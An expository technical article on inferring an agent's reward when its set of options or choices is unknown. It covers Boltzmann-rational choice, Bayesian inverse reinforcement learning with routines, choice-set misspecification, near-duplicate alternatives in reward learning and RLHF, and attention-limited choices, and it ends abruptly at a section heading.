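# Inferring an agent's reward when its set of available options is unknown

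## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and where the option set enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward, a number that scores each event by what the agent wants, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early methods that assume the observed agent acts optimally. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two uses for the inferred reward. A psychologist who models how animals learn may want the reward itself. An engineer may want a machine to copy an expert, and a machine that has inferred the expert's goal can work out new behaviour when the surroundings change.

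AI safety researchers are interested in inferring rewards because people find it hard to write down everything they want from a capable machine. The machine could instead learn it by watching them, which researchers call value learning. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave planning a city as an example of a task that would need a more robust way of setting goals than writing them by hand. They also noted that people plan with practised routines, and an observer who assumes that people weigh every step may explain those routines by preferences they do not have.

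### States, actions and Q-values

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. For someone driving across a city, the state could be the car's current junction, an action could be a single turn, and the reward could be minus the number of minutes the next stretch of road takes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

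The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. If that policy is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of continuing from where the action leads. A turn into a slow side street can have a high Q-value because a fast road lies beyond it. The turn would look like a mistake if an observer considered only the reward of the side street, so the observer has to use Q-values to explain it.

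In the inverse problem, the observer usually knows the whole process except the reward. The reward parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that fix the reward function. To test a candidate $\theta$, the observer solves the driver's planning problem as if $\theta$ were true, then checks how well the resulting Q-values account for the turns the driver took. Several candidates often fit about equally well. Ramachandran and Amir gave an example of a small process in which the agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to any of three states, including the one it just left. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. They concluded that the observer needs a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single answer.

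### The choice rule and the posterior

People do not always take the action with the highest Q-value. The usual model of their mistakes is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a' \in A} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a')\big)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. With two actions whose values differ by one unit, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

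There are principled arguments for the rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for an agent that is content, on average, with a reward within some margin of the best. Among the choice distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann form has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a smaller $\beta$. Cundy and Filan preferred an argument from limited effort, in which the agent starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good. Neither derivation shows that human mistakes follow this pattern, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for considering alternatives, including models in which people maximise values disturbed by random noise.

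Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL) runs the choice rule backwards. Let $D$ stand for the observed states and actions. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards after seeing the behaviour:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, P(\theta), \qquad P(D \mid \theta) = \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ represents what the observer believed before seeing the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a Laplace distribution, sharply peaked at zero, when most states probably have almost no reward. The likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ multiplies the choice probabilities of the separate steps. This is valid only if the agent's policy stays the same over time and each action depends only on the current state, a condition that will fail once the agent follows routines.

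The choice rule divides a term for the action the agent took by a sum over every action available to it. This sum changes with $\theta$, because $\theta$ also determines the values of the actions not taken. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior makes this easy to miss, because it folds the sum into a constant. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) writes the sum out in full. In both likelihoods, the sum runs over the environment's single-step actions, which the observer assumes are the agent's alternatives.

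An example adapted from Cundy and Filan shows how much the inferred reward can depend on which options the sum includes. A person crosses a city by taxi. They could also have walked or borrowed a friend's bicycle, which would have been fastest. The observer considers two possible rewards. Under the first, only speed matters, and the values are 2 for the taxi, 1 for walking and 4 for the bicycle. Under the second, the person also enjoys sitting in taxis, which raises the taxi's value to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. With $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probabilities, the observer gets these results.

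| Alternatives in the sum | Chance of taking the taxi if only speed counts | Chance of taking the taxi if the person enjoys taxis | Posterior probability that the person enjoys taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, walking | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Taxi, walking, bicycle | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The person took the taxi in both rows. Adding the bicycle changes the posterior because it lowers the two likelihoods by different proportions. Someone who cares only about speed would have taken the bicycle 84% of the time, so the taxi ride becomes strong evidence against that reward. If the person never considered the bicycle, this evidence is spurious.

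Jeon and colleagues made the set of alternatives a separate part of the choice rule. Later work calls this the choice set, meaning the alternatives that a person actually weighed. When a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the observer knows that the choice set is those two. But when someone demonstrates a task, the observer has to guess the choice set, and commonly assumes that it contains every trajectory the person could physically have produced. Jeon and colleagues warned that an implicit choice set is risky because the observer may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways the assumed set can differ from the real one.

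### Routines as options

A choice set describes one decision. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the observer also needs a description of the routines from which the agent builds its plans. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the one that most of the field still uses. An option, in their technical sense, has three components:

- a policy $\pi_o$, which picks the actions while the option is running;
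- a set of states in which the agent may start the option;
- a stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

In the option "drive to the central station", the policy fixes which way to turn at each junction. The starting states are the junctions from which the driver knows the way. The stopping rule gives probability 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere, or a small positive probability along the way if the driver sometimes gives up in heavy traffic. Once the option ends, the driver picks another. A primitive action, such as one left turn, is an option that always lasts one step, so the same definition covers single turns and whole journeys.

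Write $\omega$ for the option set, all the options that an agent chooses among when it plans. Cundy and Filan applied the Boltzmann rule to options in place of actions:

$$P(o \mid s, \theta, \omega) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\theta,\omega}(s,o)\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \omega} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\theta,\omega}(s,o')\big)}.$$

Here $Q_{\theta,\omega}(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward from starting option $o$ in state $s$, letting it run to its end, and then continuing to choose from $\omega$ with the same fallibility. The option set therefore fixes the terms of the sum and also affects every Q-value, because a state's value depends on what the agent will be able to do from there. Cundy and Filan call the resulting method Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning, or BIHRL.

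Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their own values, whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Cundy and Filan list it among the principles that the formula violates, but the formula satisfies it, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes.) The property matters more once the sum includes routines, because two options that produce the same move are counted separately. For example, a driver one turn short of the station can get there by making the turn or by starting the station routine, which at that point consists of the same turn, so the formula gives that turn double weight relative to other moves.

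Routines also violate the condition that lets BIRL multiply action probabilities step by step. Two drivers at the same junction may turn different ways because one is going to the station and the other to the airport. The turn depends on the option each driver is following, but the observer sees only the turn, so the likelihood has to sum over every sequence of options that could have produced the observed route.

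### Why people are thought to plan this way

The theoretical case for routines is that they reduce the computation needed for planning. Primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy, so adding routines cannot raise the best attainable reward. Routines do shorten the plan, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that hundreds of primitive steps may shrink to a handful of decisions. The drawback is that a ready-made routine may not fit the task exactly.

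Experiments suggest that people accept this trade-off. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, describe someone who goes from work to the post office via a familiar café because that route is easier to plan, even if it is not the quickest. They asked 806 participants about subgoals, the intermediate places a person heads for, in 30 networks. A model that weighs the length of the route against the effort of planning it matched the answers better than rival theories of how people ought to split up tasks. A simple rule of thumb, picking a place that lies on many of the shortest routes, matched them best.

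In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (2025), Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues had 43 licensed drivers call out routes through a network of more than 26,000 streets and timed the gap before each street name, which averaged 1.8 seconds. The drivers were quicker to name streets on the boundary between two neighbourhoods, which fits the idea that they had chosen those streets first and filled in the rest afterwards. The number of streets still to come had only a small effect on the gap, whereas a search through every possible sequence would predict a large one. However, these drivers are experts, and some of their training teaches them to look for subgoals along a line across the map. Griesbauer and colleagues also do not rule out some step-by-step search. So there is decent evidence that people plan through intermediate places,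 but much less about how they choose between routines, and these experiments do not test the assumption that people follow a Boltzmann rule over options.

### Two ways to be wrong about the option set

An observer may assume the agent has considered an alternative that it lacks or overlooks, like the bicycle. The sum in the denominator then contains a term that played no part in the decision, and the agent seems to have turned down something good. Cundy and Filan's model treats this case slightly indirectly, because it always keeps the primitive actions in $\omega$ and so never rules out anything physically possible. A person without a bicycle routine could still reach the friend's house, ask for the key and ride off, but would have to choose each small step separately and could make an error at any of them. The Q-values account for likely errors, so the plan looks less attractive than it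 would to someone who has it as a routine.

The opposite mistake is to miss a routine the agent has. Suppose a driver makes six moves in a row, and a planner who decides step by step would make each of them with probability 0.4. The sequence then has probability 0.4 to the sixth power, about 0.004. If the driver instead has a fixed routine of those six moves and starts it with probability 0.3, the sequence has probability at least 0.3, more than seventy times as high. To an observer who does not know of the routine, the sequence would seem improbable, and the observer could explain it only by adjusting the reward.

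### The taxi grid

Cundy and Filan studied the problem in a small artificial world, which is the running example from here on. Thomas Dietterich introduced it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) to test agents that learn with subtasks. A taxi moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four landmarks, red (R), green (G), blue (B) and yellow (Y). A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to another. The map below follows the standard layout in the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a widely available software version, and adds a W for the driver's workplace. Solid bars are walls, and the taxi can cross the colons.

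```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B:W|
+---------+
```

The driver has six primitive actions: moving north, south, east or west, picking the passenger up, and putting the passenger down. Each move gives a reward of −1, even when the taxi runs into a wall and stays put. Trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place gives −10. Delivering the passenger gives +20 and ends the episode. A state consists of the taxi's cell, the passenger's position (one of the landmarks or inside the taxi) and the destination, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

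Cundy and Filan then hid part of the reward from the observer. Up to five cells carry no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes the street, and the observer has to find out which cells these are. Here $\theta$ is the set of penalty-free cells. There are 68,406 such sets, including the empty one. Cundy and Filan give about 6.7 million, which counts each ordering of the same cells separately.

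Earlier work usually gave the taxi routines such as "go to B", which are exact pieces of the best plan. Cundy and Filan wanted skills that are useful without being optimal, so their driver, unlike Dietterich's, knows the way to work, which is in the cell just to the right of B. To reach B, the driver goes to the workplace and then one cell west.

On this map, the habit adds no moves if the taxi is already in the right-hand column and two moves if it is anywhere else. If the taxi is two cells north of B, the direct route is two moves south, which loses 2 points. The driver may instead go east, south, south and west, which loses 4. An observer who knows about the workplace needs no special reward to explain this detour. An observer who believes that the driver plans one step at a time can explain it by inferring that some cells carry no penalty. If the three cells that the taxi enters in the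 right-hand column have none, the detour loses 1 point and the direct route still loses 2.

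## What goes wrong when the assumed options are wrong

The earlier taxi example compared an observer who counts the bicycle among the alternatives with one who leaves it out. An observer may also be unsure whether the person thought of cycling. The following version, with hypothetical numbers, covers that case. A neutral person, who cares only about time and money, values the trip at −10 on foot, −6 by taxi and −3 by bicycle. A taxi-lover has the same values except that enjoying the ride raises the taxi's value to −2. The observer sees one taxi ride, takes β to be 1, and wants to know whether the person is neutral or a taxi-lover.

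### One ride, three observers

Only differences in value matter to the Boltzmann rule, so the arithmetic is easiest with the neutral person's taxi ride as the zero point. On that scale walking is worth −4, cycling 3 and the taxi-lover's ride 4. The exponentials of these are 0.018, 20.09 and 54.60, and the neutral person's taxi ride counts as 1. If the person considered all three ways of travelling, then

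$$P(\text{taxi} \mid \text{neutral}) = \frac{1}{0.018 + 1 + 20.09} = 0.0474, \qquad P(\text{taxi} \mid \text{taxi-lover}) = \frac{54.60}{0.018 + 54.60 + 20.09} = 0.731.$$

A taxi-lover is 0.731 / 0.0474 = 15.4 times as likely to take the ride as the other sort of person. If the person never thought of cycling, the term 20.09 drops out of both sums. The probability of taking the ride becomes 54.60 / 54.618 = 0.9997 for the taxi-lover and 1 / 1.018 = 0.982 for the other sort of person, a ratio of 1.02. An observer who considers the two choice sets equally likely averages the two probabilities for each sort of person.

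| What the observer believes | Chance of a taxi ride, neutral person | Chance of a taxi ride, taxi-lover | Odds in favour of "taxi-lover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person considered cycling | 0.047 | 0.731 | 15.4 to 1 |
| The person did not | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Either, with probability one half | 0.515 | 0.865 | 1.68 to 1 |

The odds in the last row are far below 8.2, the midpoint of the other two. A neutral person who had considered cycling would rarely have taken a taxi, so the ride is evidence that the person overlooked the bicycle. If the observer also starts with even odds on the two sorts of person, the probability that the person considered cycling falls from 50% to 28% after the ride.

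A short formula gives the size of the distortion in general. Adding an alternative $b$ to the assumed choice set $C$ multiplies the probability of the observed choice by $1 - P(b \mid \theta, C \cup \{b\})$, because everything else shrinks in proportion to make room for $b$. The odds between two candidate rewards therefore change by the factor

$$\frac{1 - P(b \mid \theta_1, C \cup \{b\})}{1 - P(b \mid \theta_2, C \cup \{b\})}.$$

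With a bicycle in mind, a taxi-lover would cycle 27% of the time and a neutral person 95%. They would choose something else 73% and 5% of the time, so being wrong about whether the person considered the bicycle can shift the inferred odds between the two rewards by a factor of about 15. Being wrong about an alternative that hardly anyone would pick under either reward, such as walking, barely changes the odds. Large errors can arise when some candidate rewards strongly favour the alternative and others do not.

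Economists met the same problem in studies of what people buy. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) describes the two extremes. A person's choice reveals that they prefer the chosen item to all the rest if they considered everything feasible, but it reveals nothing if they considered only one item, since they would have chosen it whatever their preferences.

Giving each choice set probability one half also assumes that taxi-lovers and neutral people are equally likely to think of cycling, which may be false. Suppose 80% of neutral people consider the bicycle but only 20% of taxi-lovers do, perhaps because taxi-lovers seldom own one. The odds in favor of a taxi-lover then rise to 4.0 to 1. If the percentages are swapped, the odds fall to 0.99 to 1, and the ride is almost no evidence of either preference. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) presents evidence of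 such dependence between preferences and choice sets in surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops.

Correcting the assumed options can change estimates substantially in real data. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) used cereal purchases to estimate the share each brand would have if every shopper considered every brand. In one market, General Mills led Kellogg by 32% to 28% when the analysis treated the choice sets as known, but Kellogg led by 35% to 33% when it allowed for unobserved choice sets. In another market, the same change cut Kellogg's estimated share from 29% to 10%.

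### Five ways for the two sets to disagree

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan asked which mistakes about the choice set most harm a robot that learns from people. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, plainer bag with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

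If the person does something that the robot had thought impossible, the robot can tell that its assumed set of options is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe default behaviour. They therefore studied the cases in which the person's choice lies in both the real set and the assumed one, so the robot can't detect the error from that choice. They sorted these cases by how the two sets overlap and by where the best option lies, meaning the option from either set that ranks highest under the person's true reward.

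| Class | The robot's assumed set | The best choice is in |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | is part of the person's set | both sets |
| A2 | contains the person's set and more | both sets |
| A3 | overlaps the person's set, and each has something the other lacks | both sets |
| B2 | contains the person's set and more | the robot's set only |
| B3 | overlaps the person's set, and each has something the other lacks | the robot's set only |

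Class B1 is empty, because if the robot's set is part of the person's set, it cannot contain an option that the person lacks. The peanuts belong to B2 if the shopper would have preferred the plain bag. The class depends on the true reward, which the robot is trying to infer. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the taxi passenger considered cycling. If the passenger is neutral, this is a B2 mistake, since the bicycle would have been best. If the passenger loves taxis, it is an A2 mistake and strengthens a conclusion that happens to be right.

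The experiments used four artificial 20-by-20 grids. Each square had an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the goal was in the corner opposite the start. The reward was a weighted sum of the lava a route crossed, a bonus for the goal and a constant for every time step. The robot knew the weight on the goal and had a uniform prior over the other two weights. For every class and grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets, for a total of 24 cases per class. They filled the sets from a master list of routes, each optimal under at least one candidate reward.

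In every case, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set of options. The robot inferred the reward twice, once assuming the person's real set and once assuming the wrong one, and each time planned a route using the average inferred reward. Regret is the true reward of the plan based on the real set minus the true reward of the plan based on the wrong set. It can be negative because the wrong assumption may lead to a better plan by chance.

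| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | too confident |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not confident enough |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | too confident |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | not confident enough |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | no clear direction |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical mistake did not change what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very large regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases, and the standard error of the mean is about 1.3. The experiment shows that B3 mistakes can be far worse than the others, whose largest regrets were 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2, but it does not give a precise estimate of B3's average regret.

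The effects on confidence are tendencies in these grids. In the taxi example, a needlessly large set of options has the opposite effect, moving the observer from near-indifference to 94% confidence that the person loves taxis.

### How the robot comes to believe the opposite

The disasters in B3 follow from the way Boltzmann inference weighs a choice against its alternatives. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form. Let $\phi(c)$ list the features of route $c$, here its total lava and its number of steps, and let $C_R$ be the robot's assumed set. Then

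$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(c \mid \theta, C_R) = \beta \Big[ \phi(c) - \sum_{c' \in C_R} P(c' \mid \theta, C_R)\, \phi(c') \Big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the route the person took and the average route the robot expected. If the person's route has more lava than the average, the robot raises the weight on lava. Suppose the person's route has the most lava and the most steps of any route in $C_R$. Both components of the bracket are positive for every candidate $\theta$, so the likelihood increases with the weights on lava and time. The person dislikes both, so the true weights are negative and the robot's belief moves away from them.

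This can happen only if the person's choice is the worst item in the robot's set, which only B3 allows. In the A classes, the person picks the best item of all, so the robot's set cannot contain a better one. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person considered, so if the person had at least two items, it includes those they rejected as worse.

Freedman and colleagues illustrated the difference with a person who has only two routes, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. A robot with a B2 set correctly inferred that lava is bad, but also wrongly inferred that spending more time is good, because its set included shorter routes with just as much lava. A robot with a B3 set, in which the person's route was the longest and had the most lava, concluded that the person likes both long routes and lava.

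### When mistakes cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Suppose some process draws pairs of choice sets, with the person's set first and the robot's second, and is as likely to draw $(C_x, C_y)$ as $(C_y, C_x)$. Suppose also that the person would make the same choice $c$ from either set. By the theorem, the robot's expected regret is then zero.

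To prove it, write $R(C, c)$ for the true reward the robot earns when it sees choice $c$, infers the reward on the assumption that the choice set was $C$, and acts on the result. The regret for a pair is

$$\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y) = R(C_x, c) - R(C_y, c).$$

Exchanging the two sets leaves $c$ unchanged, by the second assumption, and so only reverses the sign:

$$\text{Regret}(C_y, C_x) = R(C_y, c) - R(C_x, c) = -\text{Regret}(C_x, C_y).$$

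The first assumption makes both orders equally likely, so every regret cancels with an equal and opposite one. The same argument applies to the change in the robot's confidence.

The same-choice assumption holds in the A classes, where the best item is in both sets and the simulated person always takes it. It fails in the B classes, where, for example, a neutral person who considers only walking and taxis takes a taxi but would cycle if they also considered cycling. The assumption also fails for anyone who makes mistakes, because adding alternatives changes how often they pick each item.

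Symmetric sampling is harder to defend as a description of practice, because it assumes that robots overlook alternatives as often as they include extra ones, and in matching pairs. An engineer who assumes that a demonstrator considered every physically possible trajectory will nearly always err by including too many options. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that drawing choice sets at random is not realistic.

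In A2, a false assumption about the choice set helped on average. One reason is that the simulated person never erred, while the robot's choice rule allowed for errors. Even the robot with the right choice set therefore had a wrong model of the person, and a second error could offset the first. If a robot has both the right choice rule and the right set, standard decision theory implies that no other assumed set can give it more reward, averaged over its prior.

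### Is it safer to assume a large choice set?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large set of options. A larger set is more likely to contain everything the person considered, which turns B3 mistakes into B2 mistakes and makes A2 more common. Avoiding B3 is a real advantage, given its worst cases. The evidence that A2 is beneficial is much weaker, since a mean of −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases is indistinguishable from zero.

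Research on how travellers choose routes provides stronger support. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) simulated travellers who chose among all 15 routes through a small network. Their true weight on travel time was −2.00, meaning that they disliked longer travel times. The tutorial then estimated this weight under four assumptions about the choice set.

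| Routes in the assumed set | Estimated weight on travel time |
|---|---|
| 5 | +3.35 |
| 8 | +2.00 |
| 12 | −2.06 |
| 15 | −2.15 |

With the two smallest sets, travellers appear to enjoy spending longer on the road. The reason is similar to that in B3. The small sets contained only the more attractive routes, and the procedure added the traveller's own route whenever it was missing. A traveller who had taken a slower route therefore seemed to have chosen the slowest one available. The set of 12 left out only three routes from the full set, and these were so unattractive that including them made little difference.

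However, these travellers really did consider every route. In Freedman and colleagues' most realistic experiment, the simulated person considered fewer routes than the robot assumed. On this fifth grid, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as meaning "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its set included one more route, which avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. That route was better under the true reward, but the person did not consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava. Because of this one extra route, the robot took the demonstration as a deliberate choice, and its regret was 0.666.

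The taxi example has the same structure. Suppose the passenger is neutral and never thought of cycling. An observer who includes the bicycle to be safe arrives at odds of 15.4 to 1 against the truth. If the observer also forgets about walking, the class of the mistake changes from B2 to B3, but the odds stay at 15.4 to 1 because walking was too unattractive to matter. The class of a mistake is therefore a rough guide to its severity, which depends more on the values of the wrongly included or omitted alternatives.

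More data of the same kind may not help. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that assuming Boltzmann choice leads to the right optimal behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. A person who never thinks of the best action never takes it, so watching more of their choices would only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

The advice is therefore sound for alternatives that are unattractive under every plausible reward, since including them does almost no harm. If the person may have overlooked an attractive alternative, the observer does better to assign a probability that the person considered it, as in the last row of the taxi table, though the answer then depends on that probability.

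### Counting the same alternative twice

An observer can also go wrong by listing the same alternative more than once, even if the person knew about every alternative listed. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) works through the standard example from transport research, in which a traveller takes the car half the time and the bus half the time. Two otherwise identical buses, one red and one blue, serve the route, and each carries the traveller a quarter of the time. If the operator withdraws the blue bus, the traveller should take the red one instead and still drive half the time. But the Boltzmann rule keeps the ratio of car to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that the traveller will drive two thirds of the time.

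The extra copies distort the evidence in reward inference. Suppose the taxi passenger did consider cycling and could have used any of three nearly identical hire bicycles. An observer who lists them separately replaces the 20.09 in each sum with 60.26. The odds in favour of "taxi-lover" rise from 15.4 to 29, although the extra bicycles gave the passenger no meaningfully different way to travel. As the number of copies grows, the odds approach $e^4$, or about 55 to 1.

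Physical movement makes the problem hard to avoid, because any path has countless slight variations. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested whether people behave as the Boltzmann rule implies. Online participants saw a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a route to the left, an equally long route to the right, and a poor route that served as an attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. Another group had two more routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand route. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

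Their alternative rule divides the weight of each trajectory by the number of similar ones around it:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward of trajectory $\xi$, and $s(\xi, \xi')$ measures how similar two trajectories are and is largest when their features match. The three routes on the right then together get the weight of one route, and the prediction for going left stays at 47.5%. The observed 41% lies between the two predictions and is much closer to 47.5%. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the task was very simple.

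An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule learns too much from a demonstration with few neighbours and too little from one with many near-copies, because the near-copies add many other good trajectories to the sum and make the demonstration seem unremarkable. In simulations with known rewards, Bobu and colleagues found that the corrected rule and the Boltzmann rule each gave better inferences when the simulated people followed that rule, so the benefit of the correction depends on which rule better describes real people.

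In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The experiment tested whether the inferred reward stayed the same when the robot compared the demonstration with different random samples of trajectories. With one demonstration at a time, the reward inferred by the corrected rule varied less than the Boltzmann rule's in two of the three tasks, at least for small samples. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, it varied more. Nobody knew the true rewards in these tasks, so the experiment could not show which rule was more accurate. The correction also requires the designer to choose the features used to judge whether two trajectories are alike.

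The driver one turn short of the station is an example of this double counting. Double counting also affects routines that are only similar, such as going to the station and going to the café beside it.

Near-copies cause a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The observer knows each choice set here, because it is the two answers shown. But the fitted reward ranks answers by how often they win on average, and adding near-copies changes which answers each one is compared with. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method can change its output substantially when someone adds a near-duplicate answer. In their demonstration, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of judge, who placed different weights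 on food, art and romance. The fitted reward was highest for romance on the original data, but highest for art once the data contained near-copies.

The problem arises when people differ. If there is a single judge who follows the Boltzmann rule, and every pair is compared enough times, the standard method recovers the judge's reward regardless of the mix of answers. As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then shares its original's weight, and in the Paris test the rewards hardly changed.

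### Alternatives the person saw but misjudged

An observer who correctly lists a person's distinct options can still misjudge their reward if the person had a partial or false picture of those options. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road when they plan. In one simulated scene, the best route avoids two icy patches, where the car may slide into a parked vehicle. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both. Both drivers have the same available moves and the same dislike of crashing. An observer who assumes that both noticed the ice would have to attribute their different routes to different rewards.

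Banerjee and colleagues instead took the reward as known and inferred the driver's attention. They tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 trajectories from each, and recovered some tendencies better than others. A tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried only a small penalty if hit, was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars mattered so much to the plan that the simulated drivers usually attended to them whatever their bias.

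A person may also believe in options that do not exist. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short clips of it moving. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure, and therefore prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true layout will infer that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this error by modelling the choice as depending on the reward within each clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow, so that the false belief affects the estimate but not the reward.

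Sometimes the observer's records are incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical data may omit things the clinician saw, which can make a sensible treatment look like a mistake and distort the inferred reward. Its method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions optimal.

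When a person chooses between two visible items, there is little doubt about which options were available, but the person may still overlook a difference that matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are nearly equal in value from those where an important difference is hard to spot. Both produce choices close to 50–50, and the standard method treats both as evidence that the items are nearly equal.

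Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People attend closely when comparing B with C and barely at all in the other two comparisons. The log-odds in favour of the better item are $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, and $\varepsilon$ both for A over B and for A over C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. A majority picks the better item in every pair. No set of rewards fits all three log-odds, so the standard method gives a fit close to least squares. With C fixed at zero, A gets a reward of $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and B gets $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, so the method ranks B first even though A has the highest true reward.

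Such inconsistencies occur in real votes. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found that no set of scores, with one per model, could account for the votes (p = 0.008). The misfit was small and may come from pooling different people and questions, so it is only weak evidence that attention causes the inconsistencies.

If the observer can tell what the person neglected, it can ask about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot discard what demonstrations implied about features the person had paid little attention to, such as how close the mug came to a bystander, and ask the person about those features instead. Each question offered two trajectories, so the robot knew which options the person was choosing between. In simulation, this earned 13% more reward after five questions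 than a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, the approach again improved the inferred rewards, and telling participants which feature to watch improved them further. However, the robot in that study already knew which features had been neglected. An observer of everyday behaviour would first have to work that out.

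## Computing the likelihood when option use is hidden

An observer who knows all of a driver's routines still cannot see when the driver is using one, so the likelihood of a path is a sum over every sequence of options that could have produced it. A short recursion computes this sum exactly without listing the sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the path. Cundy and Filan, who worked out the likelihood in 2018, thought this growth would make it intractable for long paths.

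### The model

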